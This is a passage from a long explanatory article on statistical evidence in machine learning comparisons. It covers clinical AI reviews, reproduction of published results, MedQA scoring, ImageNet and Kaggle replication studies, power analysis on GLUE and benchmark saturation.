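Shah and colleagues instead ran a test across the 22 studies that compared an AI model with a non-AI method on the same patients. The AI models' median lead in AUC was 0.10, and they scored higher too consistently for chance to explain (p < 0.001). That is decent evidence that AI models tend to score higher, but it doesn't establish the lead in any particular study, and the AI model scored lower in three. The comparison also favoured AI, since the reviewers took the highest AUC on each side and most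 studies had tried more AI models than alternatives. The non-AI method was usually a logistic regression that the same researchers had just built. Shah and colleagues counted only three direct comparisons with validated clinical scores, such as the Caprini score that many surgical teams use.

A missing test should be the easiest of the three failings to fix. The original researchers already have both models' predictions for each patient and can run a paired comparison in minutes, but outsiders usually can't. Franco and colleagues found that source code was unavailable for 76.8% of the studies they reviewed. *Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension* (2026), a review of models that detect memory and thinking problems, found that only four of 17 studies gave enough information for others to calculate a patient's predicted risk.

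### Test data too similar to the training data

Most clinical researchers collect one set of patients, train a model on part of it and test the model on the rest. The test patients then come from the same hospital as the training patients, with the same scanners and diagnostic habits. *External validation* means testing the model on data from a different source, which shows whether it has learned signs of the disease or features of the place where the data came from.

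It is uncommon. None of the ten dental studies did it, and 57 of the 69 studies that Franco and colleagues reviewed did not. In the kidney review, fewer than 10% of studies did.

Scores tend to be lower when researchers validate externally. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* (Ju, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 34 studies of AI that detects or classifies fatty deposits in the neck arteries. The pooled AUC was 0.96 in the 27 studies with ordinary test sets and 0.86 in the seven with external validation. The models correctly identified 90% of affected patients in the first group of studies and 78% in the second.

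The change of data probably does not explain the whole gap of 0.10, because the two figures come from different studies of different models. Four of the seven externally validated studies attempted the hardest task in the review, telling deposits that had caused symptoms from those that had not, compared with only six of the other 27. The pooled AUC across all ten studies of that task was 0.90, so the mix of tasks would have lowered the external figure even without a change of data.

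A comparison is cleaner when the method stays the same and only the data changes. In *Machine-learning models for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data*, Akhavan Aghdam, Bozdag and Saeed (2025) made this kind of comparison using two public collections of brain scans, ADNI and OASIS, and published models that use such scans to tell Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. A model by Jain and colleagues scored 98% when trained and tested on ADNI, and 96% when trained and tested on OASIS. It scored 67% when trained on ADNI and tested on OASIS, and 68% when trained on OASIS and tested on ADNI.

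More ADNI scans would have narrowed the interval around 98% but would not have revealed this. That figure is weak evidence of performance on patients elsewhere. Ju and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, since studies with at least 200 patients had a higher pooled AUC than smaller ones (0.97 against 0.91).

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease*, found that in research on voice recordings, the same speech samples often appeared in both the training and the test set. Some kidney disease models are given part of the diagnosis as input. Doctors diagnose the disease partly from an estimate of kidney function, which they calculate from the creatinine level in the blood, and these models receive that level. Van de Putte and Speeckaert suspect this problem in a study whose models exceeded 99% accuracy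 with laboratory measurements. With only measurements that patients could take at home, the best model reached 92.5%.

Scores do not always fall sharply in external validation. A model that detects reduced kidney function from a urine dipstick, age and sex had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 on two external test sets, though its AUC did not exceed 0.80 for people aged 65 and over. A model whose score falls may also keep its lead, since its rival's score may fall just as far. Most of these reviews report how well each model did on new data, but few report whether the better of two models stayed ahead.

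### What happened when reviewers re-ran the models

Most reviewers grade only what a paper reports, but two teams also tried to reproduce some of the results. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 117 articles on Parkinson's disease, rated 28 at low risk of bias, and re-ran five, one for each main kind of data. Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues re-ran three Alzheimer's models whose code was public.

| Disease and data | Reported accuracy | Accuracy when re-run |
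|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, voice | 100% | 100% |
| Parkinson's, walking | 95.2% | 87.1% |
| Parkinson's, electrical brain activity (EEG) | 98.0% | 62.4% |
| Parkinson's, brain scans (MRI) | 90.4% | 56.7% |
| Parkinson's, handwriting (spirals) | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| Parkinson's, handwriting (meanders) | 92.2% | 79.4% |
| Alzheimer's, MRI (Jain and colleagues) | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| Alzheimer's, MRI (Mehmood and colleagues) | 98.7% | 74.2% |
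| Alzheimer's, MRI (Tomassini and colleagues) | 86% | 58% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the walking, EEG and MRI results, three of the five they re-checked, could not be reproduced. They leniently counted the handwriting result as reproducible if the data were split the right way, although one version's score fell by 13 points.

The perfect score for voice was reproducible but nearly meaningless. All 28 people in the test set had Parkinson's disease, so always answering "Parkinson's" would also have scored 100%. On MRI, the re-run model scored 56.7%. Always answering "Parkinson's" would have scored 56.6%, because the data covered 47 patients and 36 healthy people. The model also wrongly labelled five out of six healthy people as patients.

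These failures don't prove that the original figures were wrong. The EEG and MRI studies had not released their code, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the models from the published descriptions. They suggest that the EEG researchers may have started from a model already trained on other data. Code was available for the studies by Mehmood and colleagues and Tomassini and colleagues, but the re-run scores were still 25 and 28 points lower. The reviewers re-ran only eight studies, chosen partly because their data or code was available, and that is too few to estimate how often published results fail. But the gaps are many times larger than the one- or two-point leads that researchers often use to rank methods.

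Mehmood and colleagues' model also shows that reproducing a published score is separate from maintaining accuracy on new data. Its accuracy on ADNI fell well short of the published figure, but the ADNI-trained version did no worse on OASIS, scoring 78%. Jain and colleagues' model nearly matched its published score but scored 31 points lower on the other collection.

### MedQA and the Med-Gemini re-labelling

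Language models raise the same problems. The best-known medical test for them, MedQA, has a test set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reported that Med-Gemini, a family of Google models specialised for medicine, scored a record 91.1%. The previous best was 90.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-4 with an elaborate prompting method called MedPrompt.

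Med-Gemini answered 1,160 questions correctly and the other system 1,148, a lead of 12 questions, or 0.9 percentage points. If the two systems had answered separate sets of 1,273 questions, the standard error of the lead would be about 1.15 points, and the 95% interval would range from Med-Gemini being 1.4 points worse to 3.2 points better.

A paired comparison isn't possible without both systems' answers to each question, but the error totals show how much the errors would have to overlap for Med-Gemini's lead to be significant. Med-Gemini made 113 errors and GPT-4 made 125. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.043 if only Med-Gemini was right on 21 questions and only GPT-4 was right on nine, and just over 0.05 if those counts were 22 and ten. For the lead to be significant, then, GPT-4 must also have missed at least 104 of the 113 questions Med-Gemini got wrong. Two systems built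 so differently are unlikely to agree that closely. If they shared about half their errors, the p-value would be around 0.3.

The same paper reports a larger difference, which the test could support. Med-Gemini beat Google's earlier model, Med-PaLM 2, by 4.6 points, about twice the margin of error even without pairing the models' answers by question.

Saab and colleagues also checked the test by asking at least three US physicians to answer each question, judge the official answer and flag any missing information. They then repeatedly drew committees of three from these physicians and counted only unanimous votes. On that basis, 3.8% of questions lacked information such as a figure or laboratory result, 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer, and 0.7% had more than one defensible answer. These add up to 7.4% of the test, or about 94 questions, which is nearly eight times the lead.

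Removing unfit questions raised Med-Gemini's accuracy to 91.8%. A looser rule, which excluded questions by majority vote, removed up to 20.9% of the test and raised the score to 92.9%. Med-Gemini made a disproportionate share of its mistakes on the flawed questions, but the figures imply that it still matched the official answer on roughly four in five of those removed by the stricter rule. Some of those matches were with official answers that physicians had rejected. Saab and colleagues did not re-score GPT-4 on the cleaned test, so the re-labelling cannot show whether the 12-question lead would have grown, shrunk or reversed.

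Google had also trained Med-Gemini on MedQA's separate training questions, together with explanations that the model had generated itself. Saab and colleagues therefore added a test on difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which were not part of the training. Med-Gemini's ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 72.3% of cases, against 59.1% for the previous best system. This is better evidence of progress than the MedQA record, but the lead was just 1.5 points when only the first suggestion counted.

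Some of the paper's other records rest on very few questions. On a set of 46 licensing-exam questions with images, Med-Gemini scored 93.5% and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 80.4%. The 13-point lead is six questions, 43 correct against 37. Under the six-item rule, that is significant only if Med-Gemini correctly answered every question that GPT-4V did. If it missed one of those, the split would be seven to one, with a p-value of 0.07. The paper also counts 86% against 85% on a 50-question genetics test as a win, though the difference is half a question.

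By 2026, MedQA could no longer separate the best models. Vals AI, a company that independently tests language models, lists the top scores in April 2026 on its *MedQA* page as 96.52% for OpenAI's o1, 96.38% for GPT 5.1 and 96.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. First and third place differ by 0.15 points, or about two questions on a 1,273-question test, while the standard error of each score would be about 0.5 points. The top model dates from 2024, so the ranking no longer follows release order. If the physicians' estimate of wrong official answers is right, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score at most about 97%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

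No single test has taken its place. HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, grades free-text replies in health conversations, most of them with patients. MedHELM covers a wider range of clinical tasks but relies largely on private data, so outsiders can't easily repeat its results. *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, from the medical AI company Sophont, combines 20 open benchmarks. Some have checkable answers, and others have open-ended answers that another language model grades. Sophont has run the suite on 46 models.

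Medmarks ranks models by a weighted average of their win rates. A win rate is usually the share of comparisons in which a model outscores another, so a one-question lead counts as much as a 20-point lead. Combining 20 benchmarks reduces the effect of chance wins, but two models ranked close together may still be indistinguishable on most of those benchmarks.

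## Image classifiers and Kaggle contests: do small leads hold on fresh data?

The clinical reviews left largely open whether the better of two models stays ahead on new data. The best direct evidence is older and comes from image classification. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade improving models on two tests: CIFAR-10, with tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure, then ran existing models on it.

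### New test sets built the old way

For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that supplied the originals, and two members of the team labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected candidate images uploaded to the photo site Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the stated object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The researchers then chose 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

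Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order of the models barely changed. Of the 15 models in the paper's main results, none moved more than three places. Some of those models had close scores, so their leads can be compared directly:

| Test | Models compared | Lead on original images | Lead on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
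| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet over Shake-Shake | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake over Wide ResNet | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 over VGG-15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet over NASNet | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 over Inception v3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet | Inception v3 over DenseNet-161 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The first two rows are good evidence that a small lead near the ceiling can be real. AutoAugment PyramidNet scored 98.4% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, and Shake-Shake scored 97.1%. On the new test set, AutoAugment PyramidNet led by 50 images out of 2,000, which is too many for chance to explain even if the two models never missed the same image. But the original lead was small only in percentage points, since 1.3 points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is 130 images.

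PNASNet's lead of 0.4 points disappeared on fresh data, and NASNet moved into first place by a margin too small to show in the rounded scores. But 10,000 images are too few to settle a difference of 0.4 points, so this result doesn't show that PNASNet's lead was false.

### Why the order can survive when the scores do not

The fall in scores came partly from how the researchers matched the images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency. Most Flickr candidates were poorer than the images in ImageNet, so a candidate with a high estimate had often scored high by chance. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point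 fall unexplained, give or take 1.5.

Slightly harder images lower every model's score, and they need not change the order. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula. Each image has a difficulty and each model a skill, on the same scale. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a model with skill $s$ scores

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

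where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a percentage, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and 2 becomes 98%. A harder test has a higher $\mu$, which lowers every score, but the more skilled model still scores higher.

The formula also explains why the best models lost the fewest points. Suppose harder images move every model down the curve by 0.45. A model at position 2 falls from 97.7% to 93.9%, while a model at position 1 falls from 84.1% to 70.9%. The same shift reproduces the new scores of all seven CIFAR-10 models in the main results to within half a point, although their actual falls ranged from 2.9 to 12.5 points. Scores near the ceiling are close together, and a harder test spreads them out. On average, each extra point on the original CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new images, compared with 1.1 on ImageNet.

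Recht and colleagues don't offer the formula as the true explanation, and it builds in the conclusion by describing each model with a single number. A model that is better at animals and one that is better at vehicles could swap ranks if the mix of images changed.

The image models of that period mostly got the same images right and the same images wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in all 2,145 possible pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent. Only one of the two was therefore right on 15% of images instead of 38%, which reduces the standard error of a lead on 10,000 images from 0.62 percentage points to 0.39 and makes the paired interval more than a third narrower. Mania and colleagues credit the observation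 about narrower intervals to Yadav and Bottou, who had built a new test set for handwritten digits.

### What repeated use does to a test set

Their own argument concerns a different danger, *adaptive overfitting*, which occurs when researchers adopt the top scorer on one test set and build on it, adapting their work to the quirks of that set. Suppose 1,000 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 76% and with independent errors, are scored on the same test. The luckiest will typically score 0.6 points too high on 50,000 images, the size of the original ImageNet set, and about 6 points too high on 500. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes contests as a perfect example of adaptive overfitting, because competitors submit repeatedly and see each score on one fixed set.

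In theory, someone who combined $k$ models according to their scores on a test set of $n$ items could inflate the resulting score by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, that is about 14 percentage points.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on fresh ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, whereas overfitting to the original test sets should have made them lose the most. This is not conclusive, because a harder test spreads the top scores apart anyway. Stronger evidence against overfitting is that the same shift of 0.45 fits both the best and the weakest CIFAR-10 models. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons would still miss overfitting that lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

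Similarity between models helps to explain the result. Testing a thousand near-copies of a model adds little to the chance that one will score well by luck. Mania and colleagues calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 images were enough to measure about 257,000 models, all to within one point of their true accuracy, with 95% probability. Allowing for similarity made the number about four times larger. The calculation assumes that researchers choose all the models in advance, but in practice they see one model's result before they design the next. Blum and Hardt had suggested that test sets are further protected because researchers tend to react only when a model sets a new record, and so learn little about the test from the others.

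### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, makes a similar check possible in each one. It divides the test items into a public and a private part, usually at random, and contestants don't know which items are in which. They submit predictions for all the items but see only their public score until the contest ends, when the private score decides the winner. Unlike the ImageNet experiment, this check needs no second round of data collection, so the private items should be no harder than the public ones.

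*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy. In most of these 34, the average difference between public and private accuracy was between −2 and +2 points, with no tendency for public scores to be higher. The most popular contest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 items in each of its public and private test sets, and scores on the two sets were nearly identical.

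Five contests had larger gaps. One did not split its items between the public and private test sets at random. In three others, one of those sets was very small, with 90, 100 and 209 items respectively. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people.

Gaps of this size can arise without overfitting. On 100 items, the measured accuracy of a model that is 80% accurate has a standard error of 4 points. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove this error, because they are all scored on the same 100 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. That figure is only a rough guide. They base it on a plot of 32 contests, and almost all the large gaps came from classroom contests, which may have had weaker quality control.

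The study found that scores hold up well enough for most purposes, but small leads may not. Among the top 10% of submissions, public and private accuracy differed by about one point in two of the four most popular contests. That difference is minor for a score, but it is as large as many of the leads that decide contests. Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left changes of rank out of their analysis because chance alone can reorder submissions when many have nearly equal scores.

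### Winners' leads in eight medical imaging contests

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, compared winners' leads with the noise in eight Kaggle contests, five on diagnosis and three on segmentation. They measured noise by how widely the difference between public and private scores varied across submissions. They defined the lead as the gap between the best submission and the one at the top-10% mark, which would be hundredth place in a contest with 1,000 entries. If that gap is smaller than the noise, so is the gap between first and second.

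The noise was larger than the winner's lead in five of the eight contests, including those on schizophrenia, lung cancer, prostate cancer and bleeding in the skull. In a sixth contest, on marking collapsed lungs, scores fell on the private images by more than the winner's lead. The lead exceeded the noise only in the contests on COVID-19 abnormalities and on marking nerves in scans.

Lecture slides by Varoquaux give some of the test sizes: 120 cases for schizophrenia, at most 1,000 for lung cancer and 5,500 for nerves. The slides plot the differences between public and private scores on a scale from −0.2 to 0.2 for schizophrenia and from −0.04 to 0.04 for nerves. The contests' scores aren't strictly comparable, but the noise was much greater on the smaller schizophrenia test. Other factors also mattered, since the slides present a lung segmentation contest with up to 6,000 test images as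 a case of overfitting.

This measure of noise is crude because it combines the sampling error of both parts of the test and includes weak submissions along with strong ones. A paired test on the private items might therefore have confirmed some of the leads that look doubtful by this measure.

### Large tests, small tests and crowded rankings

The three studies are compatible once leads are measured in standard errors. If one model is truly one point better than another, and exactly one of the two is right on 15% of items (the average for the ImageNet models), the better model will come out ahead more than 99% of the time on a new test of 10,000 items, but only about 60% of the time on a new test of 120.

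Recht and colleagues used large test sets, and their models' ImageNet scores ranged from 21% to 83%, so most pairs were many standard errors apart. The medical contests had smaller tests and dozens or hundreds of entries bunched at the top. When a hundred entries score within a point of each other, the order near the top is largely chance, even on a fairly large test.

Later work fits this explanation. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) tested how well very small subsets of language benchmarks reproduce the full results. The subsets agreed with the full benchmarks on which of two models was better more often when the models were further apart in performance. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) reports that the top entries in a contest on classifying tissue images were statistically indistinguishable. It also found that, among the most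 popular fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 samples.

Eve and colleagues propose a partial remedy for small datasets. Researchers can randomly split the data into training and test parts many times rather than once, retrain and retest each time, and average the scores. On real data, 20 such splits reduced noise as much as a test set up to 11 times larger. In simulations with 200 splits, the equivalent increase ranged from about 5 to 15 times, depending on the method. Repeated splitting helps researchers compare methods if they have the resources to retrain each time, but it can't help them choose between two finished models.

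### Can many unproven leads add up to proven progress?

Even if each new model's lead on ImageNet is too small to prove, the leads add up to real progress. AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, scored 56.5% on the original images, and PNASNet scored 82.9%. On Recht and colleagues' new images, which no developer could have tuned a model to, the two scored 44.0% and 72.2%. The 28.2-point gain on the new images is more than 40 standard errors.

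Nearly half of the gain on the original images came from a single jump. Excluding AlexNet and a few networks designed to match it, the neural networks in the study span about 14 points. Roughly 60 networks remain, so neighbours in the ranking are a little over 0.2 points apart on average. Even on 50,000 images, two models with the average level of agreement must differ by about 0.34 points for the lead to be significant. Most of the gaps between neighbours were therefore too small to be significant, although the overall gain was clear.

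The leads can be added because every model was scored on the same test set. B's lead over A plus C's lead over B equals C's lead over A, so comparing the first and last models gives the total gain, though not which steps contributed to it.

Leads from separate papers, each with its own small test set, can't safely be added together. Suppose that 20 new methods in a row are no better than their predecessors, that each measured lead has a standard error of one point, and that journals publish only the positive leads. About ten methods will be published, and their leads will average 0.8 points and add up to about 8 points, even though there was no real progress. Medical segmentation came close to this. When Isensee and colleagues retrained newer systems alongside nnU-Net, the 2018 program, most of them failed to beat it. The remedy is to run the oldest and newest methods on the same fresh data.

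### Hardt on rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt is a computer scientist who co-wrote both the Mania and the Roelofs studies. His later essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they replicate surprisingly well, while scores do not. The most striking support comes from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its creators made as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

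That evidence covers a handful of well-known designs and doesn't extend to half-point leads among the top few models. Koyejo adds in *Compass and certificate* that a preserved ranking can guide researchers towards better models without showing that any of them is ready to use. A developer who relied on PNASNet's 82.9% would have overestimated its accuracy on new photographs of the same kinds of object by more than ten points.

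Hardt is more doubtful about today's benchmarks, which he considers fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The ImageNet models all trained on the same images, whereas language models train on huge collections of web text that differ between developers. A weaker model can therefore rank higher because its training included more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them.

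When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models, even though the top models' answers stay the same. Hardt compares this to the problems of voting systems. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

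## Language benchmarks: a 2020 power study and a 2026 saturation study

GLUE, released in 2018, was an early language benchmark that combined several tasks into one ranking. These included deciding whether a sentence from a film review was positive and whether two sentences meant the same thing. By May 2020 the best models scored at least 91% on every task measured by accuracy, and developers were still announcing new records. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculated in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* whether the test sets were large enough to support these claims.

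### Power on GLUE

The power of a comparison depends on the new model's true lead and on the share of items on which the two models agree (both right or both wrong). Nobody knows either value beforehand, so Card and colleagues assumed values for both and simulated the test. If the lead is 2 points and the models agree on 90% of items, the new model alone is right on 6% of items and the old model alone on 4%. A computer draws thousands of simulated test sets using those probabilities and runs McNemar's test on each. The power is the share of test sets on which the better model wins by a statistically significant margin.

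To choose realistic values, the researchers collected the answers of ten strong models to GLUE's test items and fitted a formula for agreement:

$$\text{agreement} = 0.41 + 0.58 \times \text{weaker model's accuracy} - 0.47 \times \text{lead}$$

On SST-2, the film review task, the best model scored 97.2%. The formula predicts that a slightly better rival would agree with it on about 97.5% of items. At that level of agreement, the smallest lead that the 1,821 test items could detect with 80% power is 1.02 points (1.04 using the approximation in the first section). For comparison, the researchers found 57 claims of a new record on a GLUE task in 14 papers and averaged the leads.

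| Task | Test items | Best score, May 2020 | Smallest lead detectable with 80% power | Average claimed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 | 1.31 |
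| MNLI (implication, familiar kinds of text) | 9,796 | 91.6% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI (implication, unfamiliar kinds of text) | 9,847 | 91.3% | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed lead was well below what the test could reliably detect. The most extreme case was WNLI, where the best model made eight errors. The smallest lead that WNLI could reliably detect was 5.26 points, or nearly eight items, so a new model would have had to correct almost all of those errors.

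The larger tasks seem to have enough test items, but their average leads include big early jumps, such as the one by Google's BERT in 2018. Leads shrank as scores rose. When Card and colleagues predicted the next record from the trend, the predicted lead was large enough to detect on only one of the eight tasks, QNLI. On MNLI with familiar kinds of text, the predicted lead was 0.12 points, but the smallest lead that could be reliably detected with its nearly 10,000 items was 0.67 points.

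Most of the 14 papers had not reported a significance test, so the 2020 study estimated what one would have found. About 46% of the 57 claims would have had adequate power, and about 51% would have been significant, though the claims that were not significant may still have been true.

These figures depend on predicted agreement, as the medical imaging study depended on borrowed congruence, but here the prediction comes from models on the same tasks and follows accuracy closely. The researchers also checked the approach on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark whose creators supplied the actual agreement between 144 models. On a separate validation set, 19 of 143 submissions had improved on the previous best by enough to give at least 80% power. Of those 19, 14 were significantly better on the test set, compared with three of the other 124. A power calculation made before the final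 test was therefore a good guide to which improvements would be significant.

### Translation scores and human ratings

Because translations can't simply be marked right or wrong, they are traditionally scored with BLEU, which rates a system from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences its translations share with human ones. BLEU is calculated over the whole test set at once. To test whether one system's lead over another could be due to chance, researchers can swap the two systems' translations for a random subset of sentences, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. If the systems are equally good, the real lead should fall within the usual range of the recalculated differences.

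Card and colleagues measured how much each swapped sentence changed the score in four comparisons of English–German systems, and based their simulation on those measurements. A test of 2,000 sentences, a typical size, had about 75% power to detect a true lead of one BLEU point. That implies a standard error of about 0.38 points, so the same test would detect a true lead of half a point only about a quarter of the time. The four comparisons gave similar estimates, but all used the same language pair.

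Experiments that compared a new system with a rival by human ratings had even less statistical power. In 41 papers from one 2019 conference, 69% of these experiments used 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. Given the variation between raters and items in most of the large datasets examined, this design had adequate power only if the true difference was at least a fifth of the rating scale, or 0.8 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

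### Why small tests exaggerate the leads they detect

When a test with low power detects a real lead, the measured lead is usually too big. In the running example, the new model is truly 2 points better and the models agree on 90% of 500 items. About 50 items are discordant, so the standard error of the lead is about 1.4 points, and a measured lead has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant. The true lead is smaller than that, so the result is significant only when chance adds at least 0.8 points, which happens about 25% of the time. Card and colleagues calculated that these significant leads average 1.9 times the true one, or nearly 4 points.

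With 2,000 items, the standard error halves and the threshold drops to about 1.4 points, below the true lead. Power rises to nearly 80%, and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1. Closer agreement between the models also lowers the standard error, so 500 items would be enough if the models agreed on 97.5% of them.

Statisticians call this a Type-M (magnitude) error. A Type-S (sign) error is a significant result that favours the worse model. Type-S errors almost never happen in the 500-item example, but they are a real risk when the true lead is tiny. With a true lead of half a point and the same 90% agreement, only about 6% of tests would be significant. Roughly one in six of those would favour the worse model, and every significant lead would be at least five times the true one.

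A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms but increases the exaggeration, because a lead then needs more luck to pass. The exaggeration comes from selecting results by their significance, so the remedies are using a larger test set or reporting every comparison, significant or not. Card and colleagues advised readers to doubt that a significant gain on MRPC would carry over to new sentences of the same kind, and suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

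### How many benchmark papers report uncertainty

Few of the researchers who build language benchmarks followed this advice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. The papers came from six leading conferences and were published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0%, about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A paper with error bars but no test counts towards that figure, so the share that ran a test may be lower. Christodoulou and colleagues found a similar share in medical imaging.

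The 16% is approximate. One expert coded each paper. A second expert independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement across all questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

The usual standard error assumes randomly sampled items, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the papers chose any of their items at random. About 12% relied entirely on data that happened to be available, and another 27% did so in part. For a benchmark built that way, a confidence interval accounts for random variation in sampling but not for the possibility that the available items differ from those the benchmark is meant to represent.

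### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied what happens when the gaps between the best models become too small to measure. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They added benchmarks from a literature search, then chose 60 text-only ones that were well documented and had usable leaderboards. They recorded the top five scores on each benchmark and properties such as its age, its size and whether its test items were public.

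In the 2026 study, a benchmark is *saturated* when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has *stagnated*, perhaps because the models share a weakness or because the scoring is noisy. A better kind of model may then pull ahead. In conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, as an example of stagnation that can end with a breakthrough.

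Neither definition mentions human performance. Models can pass the human score on a test and still differ measurably from each other.

### The saturation index

To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth scores with its standard error. With $s_1$ and $s_5$ for the two scores, written as fractions, and $n$ for the number of items:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{index} = \exp(-R^2)$$

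The index is 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Saturation is "very low" below 0.01, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, "moderate" up to 0.7, "high" up to 0.9 and "very high" from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

The index covers only the first condition in the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a proxy for the ceiling, so the top model is at the ceiling on every benchmark. LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%. It is one of the 29, but Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated and acknowledge that the two states are often hard to tell apart.

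The other peculiarity is that the standard error uses the square root of $n$ where the usual formula uses $n$. This has the same effect as cutting a test of 1,000 items to about 32, or a test of 10,000 to 100. Suppose the first and fifth models score 95% and 92% on 1,000 items. The standard error in the index is 6.2 points, so the 3-point gap is about half a standard error and the index is 0.79, or "high". With the ordinary standard error of 1.1 points, the gap is 2.7 standard errors and the index would be about 0.0006, or "very low".

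Akhtar and colleagues also give the figures for five benchmarks in detail, from which the ordinary calculation follows:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Published index | Index with the full $n$ | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
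| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 | 4.2 |
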